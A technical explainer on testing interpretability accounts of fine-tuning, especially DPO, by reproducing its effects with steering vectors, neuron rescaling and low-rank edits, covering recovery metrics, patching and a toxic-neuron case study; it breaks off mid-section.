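# Reproducing a fine-tune's effect with small edits as a test of understanding it

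## Fine-tuning, steering vectors and other small edits

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. It alters a very large number of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), most of them only a little, but the model's behaviour can change a good deal. Researchers can test their explanation of what changed by taking the base model (the model before the fine-tuning under study), making a much smaller change based on their explanation, and measuring how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour appears. The small change might be one vector added in the middle of the computation, a set of rescaled neurons, or a very simple update to a single weight matrix.

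The main case is preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people prefer. To understand the tests, readers need to know a little about how a language model computes, what preference training optimises, and how the small edits differ.

### The residual stream and the neurons that write to it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token over and over. At each token position it keeps a running vector of a few thousand numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. A stack of layers then works on this vector. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. Neither part replaces the running vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back.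 With normalisation steps left out, one layer does this:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and as the channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. This makes small edits possible, because a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 is available to every later layer, just as if layer 10 had produced it.

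The MLP part also breaks down into a sum. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x).$$

Each term belongs to one neuron. The vector $k_i$ determines which inputs the neuron responds to, $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input. The value vector $v_i$ is fixed once training ends, so the input affects how much the neuron writes along that direction but not the direction itself. Many current models use a gated design in which $m_i$ is a product of two factors, but *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same sum holds. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models the paper studies, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers,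 all writing to a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

Some value vectors have a recognisable meaning. Geva and colleagues identified the words whose probability each vector raises most, and found one vector in GPT-2 that favoured "drinks", "coffee" and "tea". Most are less clear. In a random sample of GPT-2's value vectors, annotators could tie 37% of the top words to a shared concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. An explanation in terms of neurons therefore relies on units that people can only partly interpret.

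### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference dataset consists of triples: a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a person preferred, and an answer $y_l$ that the person rejected. The older way of using such data first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution, in which the best model $\pi$ satisfies

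$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Here $r$ is the reward. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so the unknown last term cancels. What remains is a loss that researchers can minimise directly on the pairs. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$:

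$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

In these formulas:

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$;
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO;
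- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how heavily the underlying problem penalises departures from the reference model;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

At the start the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, with $\beta = 0.1$. The quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to about 0.47. Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

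The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a model that lowered the preferred answer by 1 and the rejected one by 6 would have the same loss, 0.47. The loss also doesn't constrain how the weights change to widen that gap, so researchers have to find out afterwards which change the training made.

### Four kinds of edit

Researchers make four basic kinds of edits to a base model. The last column below shows how many adjustable numbers each kind has for a single MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose output matrix has about 58.7 million entries.

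| Edit | Change | What it adds to the layer's output | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | $h' = h + c\,s$ | $c\,s$ | 4,096 |
| Rescaled neurons | $m_i' = (1+\lambda_i)\,m_i$ | $\sum_i \lambda_i m_i v_i$ | up to 14,336 |
| Rank-one update | $W' = W + b\,a^\top$ | $(a \cdot x)\,b$ | 18,432 |
| LoRA adapter, rank 8 | $W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$ | $\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} (a_j \cdot x)\,b_j$ | 147,456 |

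A steering vector $s$ is a fixed vector, scaled by a number $c$, that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that this is the same as changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output whatever the input. But choosing where to add the vector can make the edit depend on the input. For example, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that had to work out which real city a codename such as "City 12345" referred to, and they added their vector only at the codename's tokens.

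Rescaling neurons leaves every value vector unchanged but alters how strongly each one contributes. The effect depends on the input, because a neuron that is inactive on a sentence contributes nothing at any scale. Multiplying $m_i$ by a factor changes the layer's output exactly as multiplying $v_i$ by that factor would, so researchers can make this edit permanently in the weights.

A rank-one update changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two vectors, $b$ and $a^\top$. The edited layer computes $W'x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b$, so it adds $b$ to the output in proportion to how far the input $x$ points along $a$. A LoRA adapter is a sum of $r$ such updates. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix and train only two thin matrices, $A$, whose rows are the $a_j$, and $B$, whose columns are the $b_j$. Their product $BA$ is scaled by a fixed factor $\alpha/r$.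 *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes such an adapter as a set of conditional steering vectors, where the rows of $A$ detect something in the input and the columns of $B$ are the directions that those detections switch on.

A two-dimensional example shows how a rank-one update relates to a steering vector. Take $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (0, 2)$, so that

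$$b\,a^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $x = (1, 0)$, the dot product $a \cdot x$ is 1 and the update adds $(0, 2)$. For $x = (3, -1)$, the dot product is 2 and it adds $(0, 4)$. For $x = (1, -1)$, the dot product is 0 and it adds nothing, and for $x = (-1, 0)$, it adds $(0, -2)$. The update always acts along the same line, but its size and sign depend on the input. If the layer only receives inputs whose two coordinates sum to 1, such as $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$, the dot product is always 1 and the update always adds $(0, 2)$. On those inputs, it is indistinguishable from the steering vector $(0, 2)$. In general, a rank-one update acts as a constant steering vector only when $a \cdot x$ is the same for every input the layer receives. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes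 a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

An adapter of higher rank could write in many directions, but it may use only a few. Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and compared the vectors it added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so in practice the adapter used one direction. This doesn't show that it acts as a steering vector, because cosine similarity ignores length and the absolute value hides the sign. An adapter that added a large amount of that direction on one token and a small negative amount on the next would give the same result.

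It is unclear in each case how much this matters for behaviour. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) suggests that adding the same vector at every token may limit performance and partly explain the gap between steering and full training, and it replaces the vector with a rank-4 LoRA so that the added amount can vary. However, a constant vector can still have a varying effect. Meral and colleagues added the same vectors to image generators for every prompt, and the generators still became better at drawing the particular words each prompt asked for. The effect varies because the later layers mix the constant vector with everything else in the stream.

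### Activation patching between two models

Before choosing an edit, researchers usually want to know where in the network the fine-tune's effect lies. Activation patching is the standard tool. In its original form it uses one model and two inputs: the researcher records an activation on one input, inserts it while the model processes the other, and watches the output. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced a version for comparing models, which keeps the input fixed and varies the model. The procedure has three steps:

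1. Run the fine-tuned model on an input and record the activation of interest, such as the output of one attention head.
2. Run the base model on the same input, and overwrite that one activation with the recorded value.
3. Let the rest of the base model finish as usual, and compare its output with those of the two unaltered models.

The paper applied this to entity tracking, which means keeping track of which object is where in a text. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from two fine-tuned models into Llama-7B was enough to raise its performance to their level. For preference tuning, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swapped the hidden states of a single layer between a base and a tuned model and measured the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers. This gap is close to what DPO trains.

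Patching only partly locates the cause of a fine-tune's effect. The residual stream after layer 10 contains the output of the first ten layers. If patching it there makes the base model behave like the fine-tuned one, the changes to later layers were not needed, but the cause could be anywhere in those ten. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about single components, which may look important because they pass on or amplify a signal from upstream. They therefore copy the weights of one head or neuron, rather than its activations, from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and check whether an internal state associated with following instructions returns.

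Patching can also test a hypothesis about where a fine-tune's effect lies. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in a Fourier plane chosen for its geometry raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a low-dimensional slice chosen from the actual differences between the two models raised it to 73.0%. The effect was low-dimensional, but it was not in the plane that the geometry suggested.

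### Derived, copied and fitted edits

An exact patch requires running the fine-tuned model alongside the base model to supply a value for each new input. Other edits can be applied without running the fine-tuned model, and what their success can prove depends largely on where their values came from.

Researchers work out a derived edit from an explanation alone. Yang and colleagues concluded that DPO reduces toxic language by shifting many neurons' activations slightly, each in a direction that depends on whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity. If that is right, it should be possible to imitate DPO without looking at a DPO-trained model. So they took the base model and a simple toxicity classifier, and rescaled neurons' activations by $1-\alpha$ or $1+\alpha$ depending on the orientation of their value vectors.

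Some edits copy their values from the fine-tuned model. The same researchers also recorded each neuron's average activation after DPO and set neurons in the base model to those averages. *First-Order Steering* (2026) starts from weights instead, using a first-order approximation to compute steering vectors from trained LoRA adapters.

Researchers train a fitted edit toward a target, such as a wanted behaviour. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a steering vector trained on pairs of answers, using an objective modelled on DPO's, to make the answer that shows the wanted behaviour more likely and its opposite less likely. The target can also be the fine-tuned model itself. Meral and colleagues adjusted their vectors until the base model's predictions matched the fine-tuned model's.

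Derived, copied and fitted edits show different things even when they work equally well. A derived edit is predicted from the explanation, and a wrong explanation would most likely have produced a useless edit. A copied edit shows that the chosen neurons or directions carry the effect, but not why they took the values they did. A fitted edit shows only that some change of that size and form can produce the behaviour, because the optimiser was free to find a change that the fine-tune never used.

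Meral and colleagues give the clearest measurements of how much copied and fitted edits can differ. They built two sets of steering vectors with the same layout for an image generator that reinforcement learning had made better at rendering text. The copied set, which averaged the activation changes caused by the training, gave 21.5% of the improvement, while the fitted set gave 94.4%. When they removed the part of the fitted vectors that pointed along the copied ones, the remainder kept 96% of the fitted gain, so the average change contained almost none of the direction that worked. The two sets agreed much better on a different target, a score for human preference. There the copied vectors gave 61.0% of the gain and the fitted ones 90.8%, and the copied vectors fell behind mainly because they were too short. Despite the low overlap on text rendering, the fitted vectors may still work in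 the same way as the fine-tune, because most of the gain in both the steered and the fine-tuned generator vanished when the researchers stopped image tokens from reading the altered text tokens.

Fitted vectors can differ widely from each other. Wang and colleagues retrained a steering vector for the same task from different random starting points and got vectors with low cosine similarity. If several quite different vectors work, the success of any one is poor evidence that it is the direction the fine-tune learned. They also extracted a vector from their trained adapter. This copied edit stays closer to the original. It matched the adapter in early layers but varied more and generalised less well.

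Fitted edits are more informative when they fail. If careful training cannot produce a steering vector that reproduces a behaviour, then no explanation that amounts to a single steering vector at the same location in the model can be complete.

In practice, an edit can fall into more than one category. Yang and colleagues built their rescaling edit without anything from the DPO-trained model, but they compared several settings for the share of neurons to edit and favoured the one that best balanced low toxicity with intact language quality. The explanation deserves credit mainly for the direction of each change, because the extent came partly from the score.

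The same small edits have an older and much more common use, which is to reduce the resources that fine-tuning needs. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA for this purpose. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the file to store for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, with task scores on a par with full fine-tuning or better. An engineer who wants that saving needs only a good score, and doesn't need to know whether $a$ detects anything a person could name or whether full fine-tuning would have changed the model in a similar way. Hu and colleagues also found that a very small update, of rank one or two, can be enough even in a model of that size. But their adapters are fitted edits trained on the task, and they aren't based on an explanation that the score could confirm or refute.

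## The argument from reproduction and the score it uses

For a small edit's score to count as evidence about an explanation, something has to connect the two. The connection is an argument with two premises and a prediction:

1. The explanation covers everything in the fine-tune that produces the behaviour.
2. The edit puts what the explanation describes into the base model, and nothing else that affects the behaviour.
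3. The edited base model will therefore behave like the fine-tuned model.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to models trained to reason at length. They take a close match as a sign that their account captures the essential difference between the base and fine-tuned models, and a poor match as a sign that training taught something their edit cannot represent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier developed *causal scrubbing*, a method for single models based on a similar premise. Researchers scramble whatever should be irrelevant under a hypothesis, and if the hypothesis explains the behaviour, performance should stay the same.

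If the prediction fails, at least one premise is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. On a generator trained to draw the combinations of objects that a prompt asks for, the averaged steering vectors of Meral and colleagues gave only 12.2% of the improvement, while fitted vectors gave 95.9%. The average was therefore a bad choice of shift, and a researcher who tested only the average would have dropped the idea that a constant shift explains the gain. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their own weakest results may also come from poorly optimised vectors. One way to tell whether the form of the edit or the particular edit is at fault is to compare a failed edit with the best edit of the same form, the skyline.

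A successful edit doesn't prove the premises, because edits built from other explanations, or from none, may also succeed. How much a success supports an explanation depends on how likely the edit was to work if the explanation were wrong. Suppose edits built from right explanations work 90% of the time and edits built from wrong ones work 10% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by nine. If an optimiser could find a working edit 80% of the time even under a wrong explanation, the same success would multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

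### Recovery

Most edits reproduce part of a behaviour, so researchers usually report a share:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{base}}}.$$

$S$ is a model's score on some set of prompts, and $R$ is recovery. Recovery is 0 if the edit leaves the score unchanged, 1 (or 100%) if the edited model scores the same as the fine-tuned one, and negative if the edit moves the score the wrong way. The residual gap is $1 - R$. The formula also works for a loss, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

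The score divides by the gap between the base and fine-tuned models, so errors are magnified when that gap is small. Venhoff and colleagues tested a model with half a billion parameters on 1,000 math problems. The base model solved 28.8%, the edited model 39.2% and the fine-tuned model 38.5%, which gives a recovery of 107.4%. The edited model solved only about seven more problems than the fine-tuned model. A change of 1.5 points in the edited model's score, roughly one standard error for a test of this size, would change the recovery by 15 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B on easier problems, where the gap was 48.7 points, the same change would move the recovery by 3 percentage points. The base and edited models always took the most likely token, while the fine-tuned model sampled, which may have lowered its score and narrowed the gap.

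Medical researchers have had the same trouble with ratios of this kind, such as the share of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* warns that this share is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people, can fall below zero or rise above one, and can look large when the effect itself is trivial. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* warns that a related ratio has wide confidence intervals unless the total effect exceeds about four standard errors. A researcher with a small gap can avoid the ratio by using a count instead. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) counts how often a patched model still ranks the right text above the wrong one, and the same count would suit preference pairs.

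A recovery above 100% is not always noise. On one video generator, Meral and colleagues' fitted vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain in reward, with a 95% interval from 106.5% to 118.0%. The fitting had not used the reward, so any remaining mismatch with the trained generator could raise the reward as easily as lower it. Recovery can also exceed 100% because some parts of a network consistently make its performance worse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an analysis that includes half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover everything, or more.

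For a test of understanding, 112% is as far from a match as 88%. Averages can hide such misses, since 120% on one task and 80% on another average to 100%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy through language models, treats values above 100% as overshoot and reports them without clipping. Researchers can also compare the two models' whole output distributions with a measure such as KL divergence, which counts deviations in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such a measure also picks up many differences that nobody cares about.

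The choice of metric can change recovery just as much. For a yes-or-no question, for example, the margin is the model's logit, or raw score, for the right answer minus its logit for the wrong one. Suppose the margin is −3 for the base model and +3 for the fine-tuned model. The table shows the recovery for an edit that brings the margin to −1 and for one that brings it to +1.

| Metric | Margin after edit: −1 | Margin after edit: +1 |
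|---|---|---|
| Margin | 33% | 67% |
| Probability of the right answer | 24% | 76% |
| Log loss | 58% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero. Most of the improvement in log loss comes from moving away from a confident mistake, so even the edit that leaves the answer wrong recovers more than half of it. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the margin most, because each part of a transformer adds to it roughly independently, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But if the base model strongly favours the wrong answer, an edit that damages the model indiscriminately will pull the margin towards zero and look like partial success. The same can happen with preference-tuned models when researchers measure the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers,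 so they also need to check each answer's log-probability.

An edit can also have a high recovery and still produce a bad model. If the base model's loss on yes-or-no questions is 5.0 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.1, an edit that recovers 80% of the difference produces a model with a loss of 1.08. A model that always gave each answer a probability of one half would have a lower loss, 0.69.

### Keeping a change and undoing it

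Recovery measures what a change can do on its own, not whether the fine-tuned model needs it. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, measured both in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest caption. They fine-tuned the last six layers of CLIP's image half, a transformer with a residual stream, attention and MLPs, and left the caption vectors fixed. They did this with a large version of CLIP on synthetic financial charts showing 13 patterns, photographs of flowers, satellite images of land use and photographs of aircraft, and with a smaller version on the flowers again, making five settings in all.

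They divided the weight changes into groups. Query-key changes affect which positions an attention head reads from, value-output changes affect what it copies from them, and MLP changes affect the neurons. They then edited the models in two ways:

- Retention keeps one group's changes and returns all the others to their pretrained values. The result is a recovery score for that group.
- Reversion returns one group to its pretrained values and keeps the others. The result is a cost, the accuracy that the fine-tuned model loses.

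Both are copied edits, since every value comes from one of the two models. They are also large compared with a steering vector. The value-output matrices hold a sixth of the weight-matrix entries in each trained layer, and the MLP matrices hold two thirds.

On the charts, the pretrained model had an accuracy of 0.136 and the fine-tuned model 0.985. With only the value-output changes, accuracy was 0.822, so their recovery was

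$$\frac{0.822 - 0.136}{0.985 - 0.136} = \frac{0.686}{0.849} \approx 0.808.$$

The MLP changes alone recovered 0.989. When Liao and colleagues undid the value-output changes in the fine-tuned model, its accuracy stayed at 0.985. A researcher who tried only reversion might have concluded that the value-output changes did nothing, while one who tried only retention might have thought they explained most of the fine-tune's effect.

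An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an image starts with a margin of −3, the value-output changes add 4 and the MLP changes add 6. Either group alone makes the answer right, with a margin of +1 or +3, so each recovers 100% and the recoveries sum to 200%. Undoing the value-output changes lowers the margin from +7 to +3, and the answer stays right. Each group is therefore sufficient but not necessary. If each group added only 2, neither would be enough alone and both recoveries would be zero, but undoing either would make the answer wrong again.

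Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to an OR gate, where one input is enough, and an AND gate, which needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that in circuits made of such gates, restoring parts one at a time identifies OR gates completely but misses parts of AND gates. Removing parts one at a time does the reverse, so a researcher needs both tests.

The measurements on CLIP suggest that much of the surplus comes from the accuracy threshold. On the charts, the recoveries of the value-output, query-key and MLP changes sum to 213% in accuracy but 112% in margin. Across the five settings, the sums range from 130% to 218% in accuracy and from 84% to 112% in margin. The value-output changes also had an effect in the fine-tuned chart model, where undoing them lowered the average margin from 7.58 to 6.06 but left accuracy the same and the loss statistically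 unchanged. The average margin fell in the other four settings too.

| Setting | Pretrained accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Recovery, value-output only | Recovery, MLP only | Cost of undoing value-output | Cost of undoing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.136 | 0.985 | 0.808 | 0.989 | 0.000 | 0.014 |
| Flowers, large model | 0.787 | 0.990 | 0.547 | 0.862 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| Satellite images | 0.470 | 0.977 | 0.869 | 0.960 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
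| Aircraft | 0.311 | 0.743 | 0.428 | 0.682 | 0.061 | 0.127 |
| Flowers, small model | 0.697 | 0.974 | 0.438 | 0.808 | 0.030 | 0.124 |

Liao and colleagues predicted that undoing the value-output changes would have little effect and that those changes alone would recover at most 0.25, while the MLP changes would recover at least 0.50. The lowest value-output recovery was 0.428, so the prediction failed. Only the retention test showed this, and the small effect of removal could easily have been read as confirming their view of where the adaptation was. They had written the prediction down beforehand, though without an outside timestamp, and they designed the loss, margin and random-subset tests after seeing the accuracy results.

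The researchers call two groups of changes operationally redundant when each recovers a substantial share alone and undoing either one lowers accuracy by no more than 5 points. The charts, the satellite images and the flowers with the large model met this standard. The other two settings did not, because undoing the MLP changes there lowered accuracy by more than 12 points. The researchers also checked whether the groups fixed the same mistakes by the pretrained model. Each group alone corrected the same 79% of the misclassified images on the charts, but only 25% on the aircraft. Two groups that each fix most errors must overlap heavily, and the overlap on the charts was only 1.8 percentage points above what independent corrections would produce, compared with 11.4 for the aircraft. Even a large overlap wouldn't show that the two groups compute the answer in the same way.

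To test whether the recovery of 0.8 depended on choosing the value-output weights, Liao and colleagues instead kept random sets of weight changes with the same number of entries in each layer. On the charts, the random sets recovered about 0.555 of the improvement in loss, compared with 0.745 for the value-output weights. The value-output weights recovered more than all ten random sets in every setting, by 0.19 to 0.29 on average, so the choice of weights matters. But on the charts, a random sixth of the weights still recovered nearly three quarters as much as the value-output weights. The random sets matched the value-output group in number of entries but not in the size of the changes. The MLP group had no such control, and since it has four times as many weights as the value-output group, its higher recovery may partly reflect its size.

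Liao and colleagues also tested explanations in words. They took the main directions in each head's value-output changes and looked for matching phrases. On the charts, 41 of 96 heads had directions that matched financial terms, compared with none after training on the same images with generic captions. They then deleted the matching directions from models that kept only the value-output changes. In every setting, this reduced recovery more than deleting random directions did. The extra drop was 0.37 on the charts, 0.74 on the satellite images and only 0.08 on the flowers with the large model. They had required the deletion to remove at least half of the recovery, and only the satellite images met that standard. The deletion also removed whatever the pretrained weights wrote along those directions, so it didn't isolate the fine-tune's effect. A direction with a clear label can therefore contribute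 a lot or very little to the new behaviour.

### What carries over to language models

These are image classifiers, all trained with the same recipe, and each makes one choice from a fixed list. A language model makes a new choice at every token, and each choice affects the ones after it. The CLIP percentages therefore don't predict how much of a preference fine-tune any group of weights would recover. The relation between keeping and undoing a change also holds for language models, because they too have parts that can compensate for one another. Heimersheim and Nanda cite cases where researchers disabled an important attention head and other heads took over part of its work. In one study, the other heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

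Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found redundancy of this kind in fine-tuned language models. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film, then ran each base model with the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens only. For some models and sentence forms, using those weights at either the first actor's name or the last token before the answer alone was enough to retrieve the fact. Using them at both places recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. A test that removed the weights from one place at a time could have missed the role of either place.

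Other language-model results show less redundancy. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) removed adapters from a model trained to reason. The model still beat the base model without its attention adapters, but it performed badly without its MLP adapters and fell below the base model on one of three tasks. By contrast, undoing the MLP changes in CLIP never lowered performance by more than 13 points.

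A weight change's effect also depends on the other changes in the model. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) took the weight changes from fine-tuning an ordinary language model and added them to a related model that writes by filling in masked words. The MLP changes produced most of the effect when that model had no fine-tuning of its own, but when it did, the best result needed the attention changes as well. So a claim that the MLP changes recover most of the effect is incomplete unless the researcher says what other changes the model contained.

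### What to report with a recovery score

A recovery score should come with an interval and the three raw scores used to calculate it, so that readers can see the size of the gap. Liao and colleagues also required fine-tuning to raise accuracy by at least 20 points on their standard datasets. They left out a dataset of pet photographs because CLIP was already too good at it. The flowers dataset with the large model passed narrowly, with a gain of 20.3 points, and the interval for its value-output recovery runs from 0.50 to 0.60. The report should name the metric and include at least one continuous metric, since accuracy can jump or stay the same while the margin changes steadily.

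The baselines need the same prompts and the same way of generating answers. It also helps to know how well the fine-tuned model reproduces its own results. Meral and colleagues took images of object combinations that the base generator got wrong and the trained one got right. Their steering vectors fixed 91.4% of them. The trained generator, run again from different random noise, got 93.3% of the same cases right. The vectors therefore fall about 2 points short of the trained generator's own repeat score, compared with about 9 points short of 100%.

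Controls should match the edit in size and, where possible, in strength. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced their learned vectors with random ones of equal length, recovery fell below zero, so a disturbance of that strength was not enough to produce the effect. A control can also expose a gap in the explanation. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) copied attention patterns between two versions of the Tulu language model. Copying a band of middle layers gave transfer scores of 0.72 and 0.73, but copying two random sets of layers outside the band gave scores of 0.63 to 0.74, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. Both random sets contained layer 17, which the researchers then tested separately. For edits of different sizes, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest plotting recovery against size, because 80% recovery from 1% of the components is more impressive than 90% from 10%.

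Researchers should also report the edit's side effects alongside the score. *Many Biases, One Circuit* studied how cues in a prompt sway a model's answers, and the researchers checked that the model still answered questions without cues correctly after every swap of the layers they had identified. The equivalent check for an edit meant to reproduce preference tuning is to measure fluency and unrelated abilities in the base, edited and fine-tuned models, since the fine-tune may have changed these abilities too.

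Finally, the score should use different prompts from those used to build the edit or choose its strength. Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each model, chose the best set using one group of problems, and reported results on others. Even then, the measured recovery applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so an edit that matches a fine-tuned model on short questions may not match it in a long conversation.

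## Editing neurons to reproduce DPO's effect on toxicity

The most complete attempt to reproduce a preference fine-tune with small edits concerns toxic language. One team used DPO to train models to avoid it, and attributed the result to changed activations in a few neurons that promote toxic words. A second team copied those activations into the base model, found that this did not reproduce most of the effect, and developed its own explanation and edit. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, was also an author of the second, which came out in 2025.

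### The toxic-neuron explanation

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the base model's residual stream, to tell toxic internet comments from harmless ones. It was right 94% of the time. The probe's weights form a vector that gives a direction in the residual stream associated with toxicity. The researchers then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors point most nearly in that direction. The closest of these vectors promote recognisable words. For example, one in layer 19 promotes "garbage", "trash" and several obscenities.

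The researchers generated the preference pairs with GPT-2 instead of collecting them from people. They had the model continue sentences from Wikipedia twice, once normally and once while they used the probe to push its activations towards toxicity. They treated the normal continuation as the preferred one in each of the 24,576 pairs. To measure DPO's effect, they had the model continue 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. DPO lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.208.

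DPO had hardly changed the weights, which all had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier versions. The toxic value vectors were still in place, but the toxic neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues traced this to a fairly constant offset that training had added to the residual stream, moving it out of the region where those neurons respond. The offset came from small changes to very many value vectors in earlier layers, mostly in neurons that are inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If its activation is −0.1 and training moves its value vector by $d$, the stream moves by $-0.1d$. This explains why most of the value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset they produced. The researchers found no such pattern in Llama 2, where the gates that scale the toxic neurons had closed instead.

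The researchers tested the explanation by trying to bring toxicity back. In the DPO-trained GPT-2, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. These vectors determine how strongly each neuron responds. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above the base model's score. In Llama 2, where DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, forcing open the gates of eight toxic neurons raised it to 0.217, restoring 36% of what training had removed. These results show that the neurons can still make the model toxic, but they are weaker evidence that DPO works by making them less active. DPO had barely changed those key vectors, and multiplying them by ten might make a model toxic regardless of how its training had worked.

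### Patching the toxic neurons

If DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, then setting those neurons to their post-DPO activations in the base model should reproduce the effect. Yang and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, after training each with DPO on pairs like those Lee and colleagues had made. They trained a new probe for each model, took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it, and set each one to its average activation in the DPO-trained model. The averages came from the same 1,199 prompts, with 20 tokens generated for each. A different classifier, Detoxify, scored the text.

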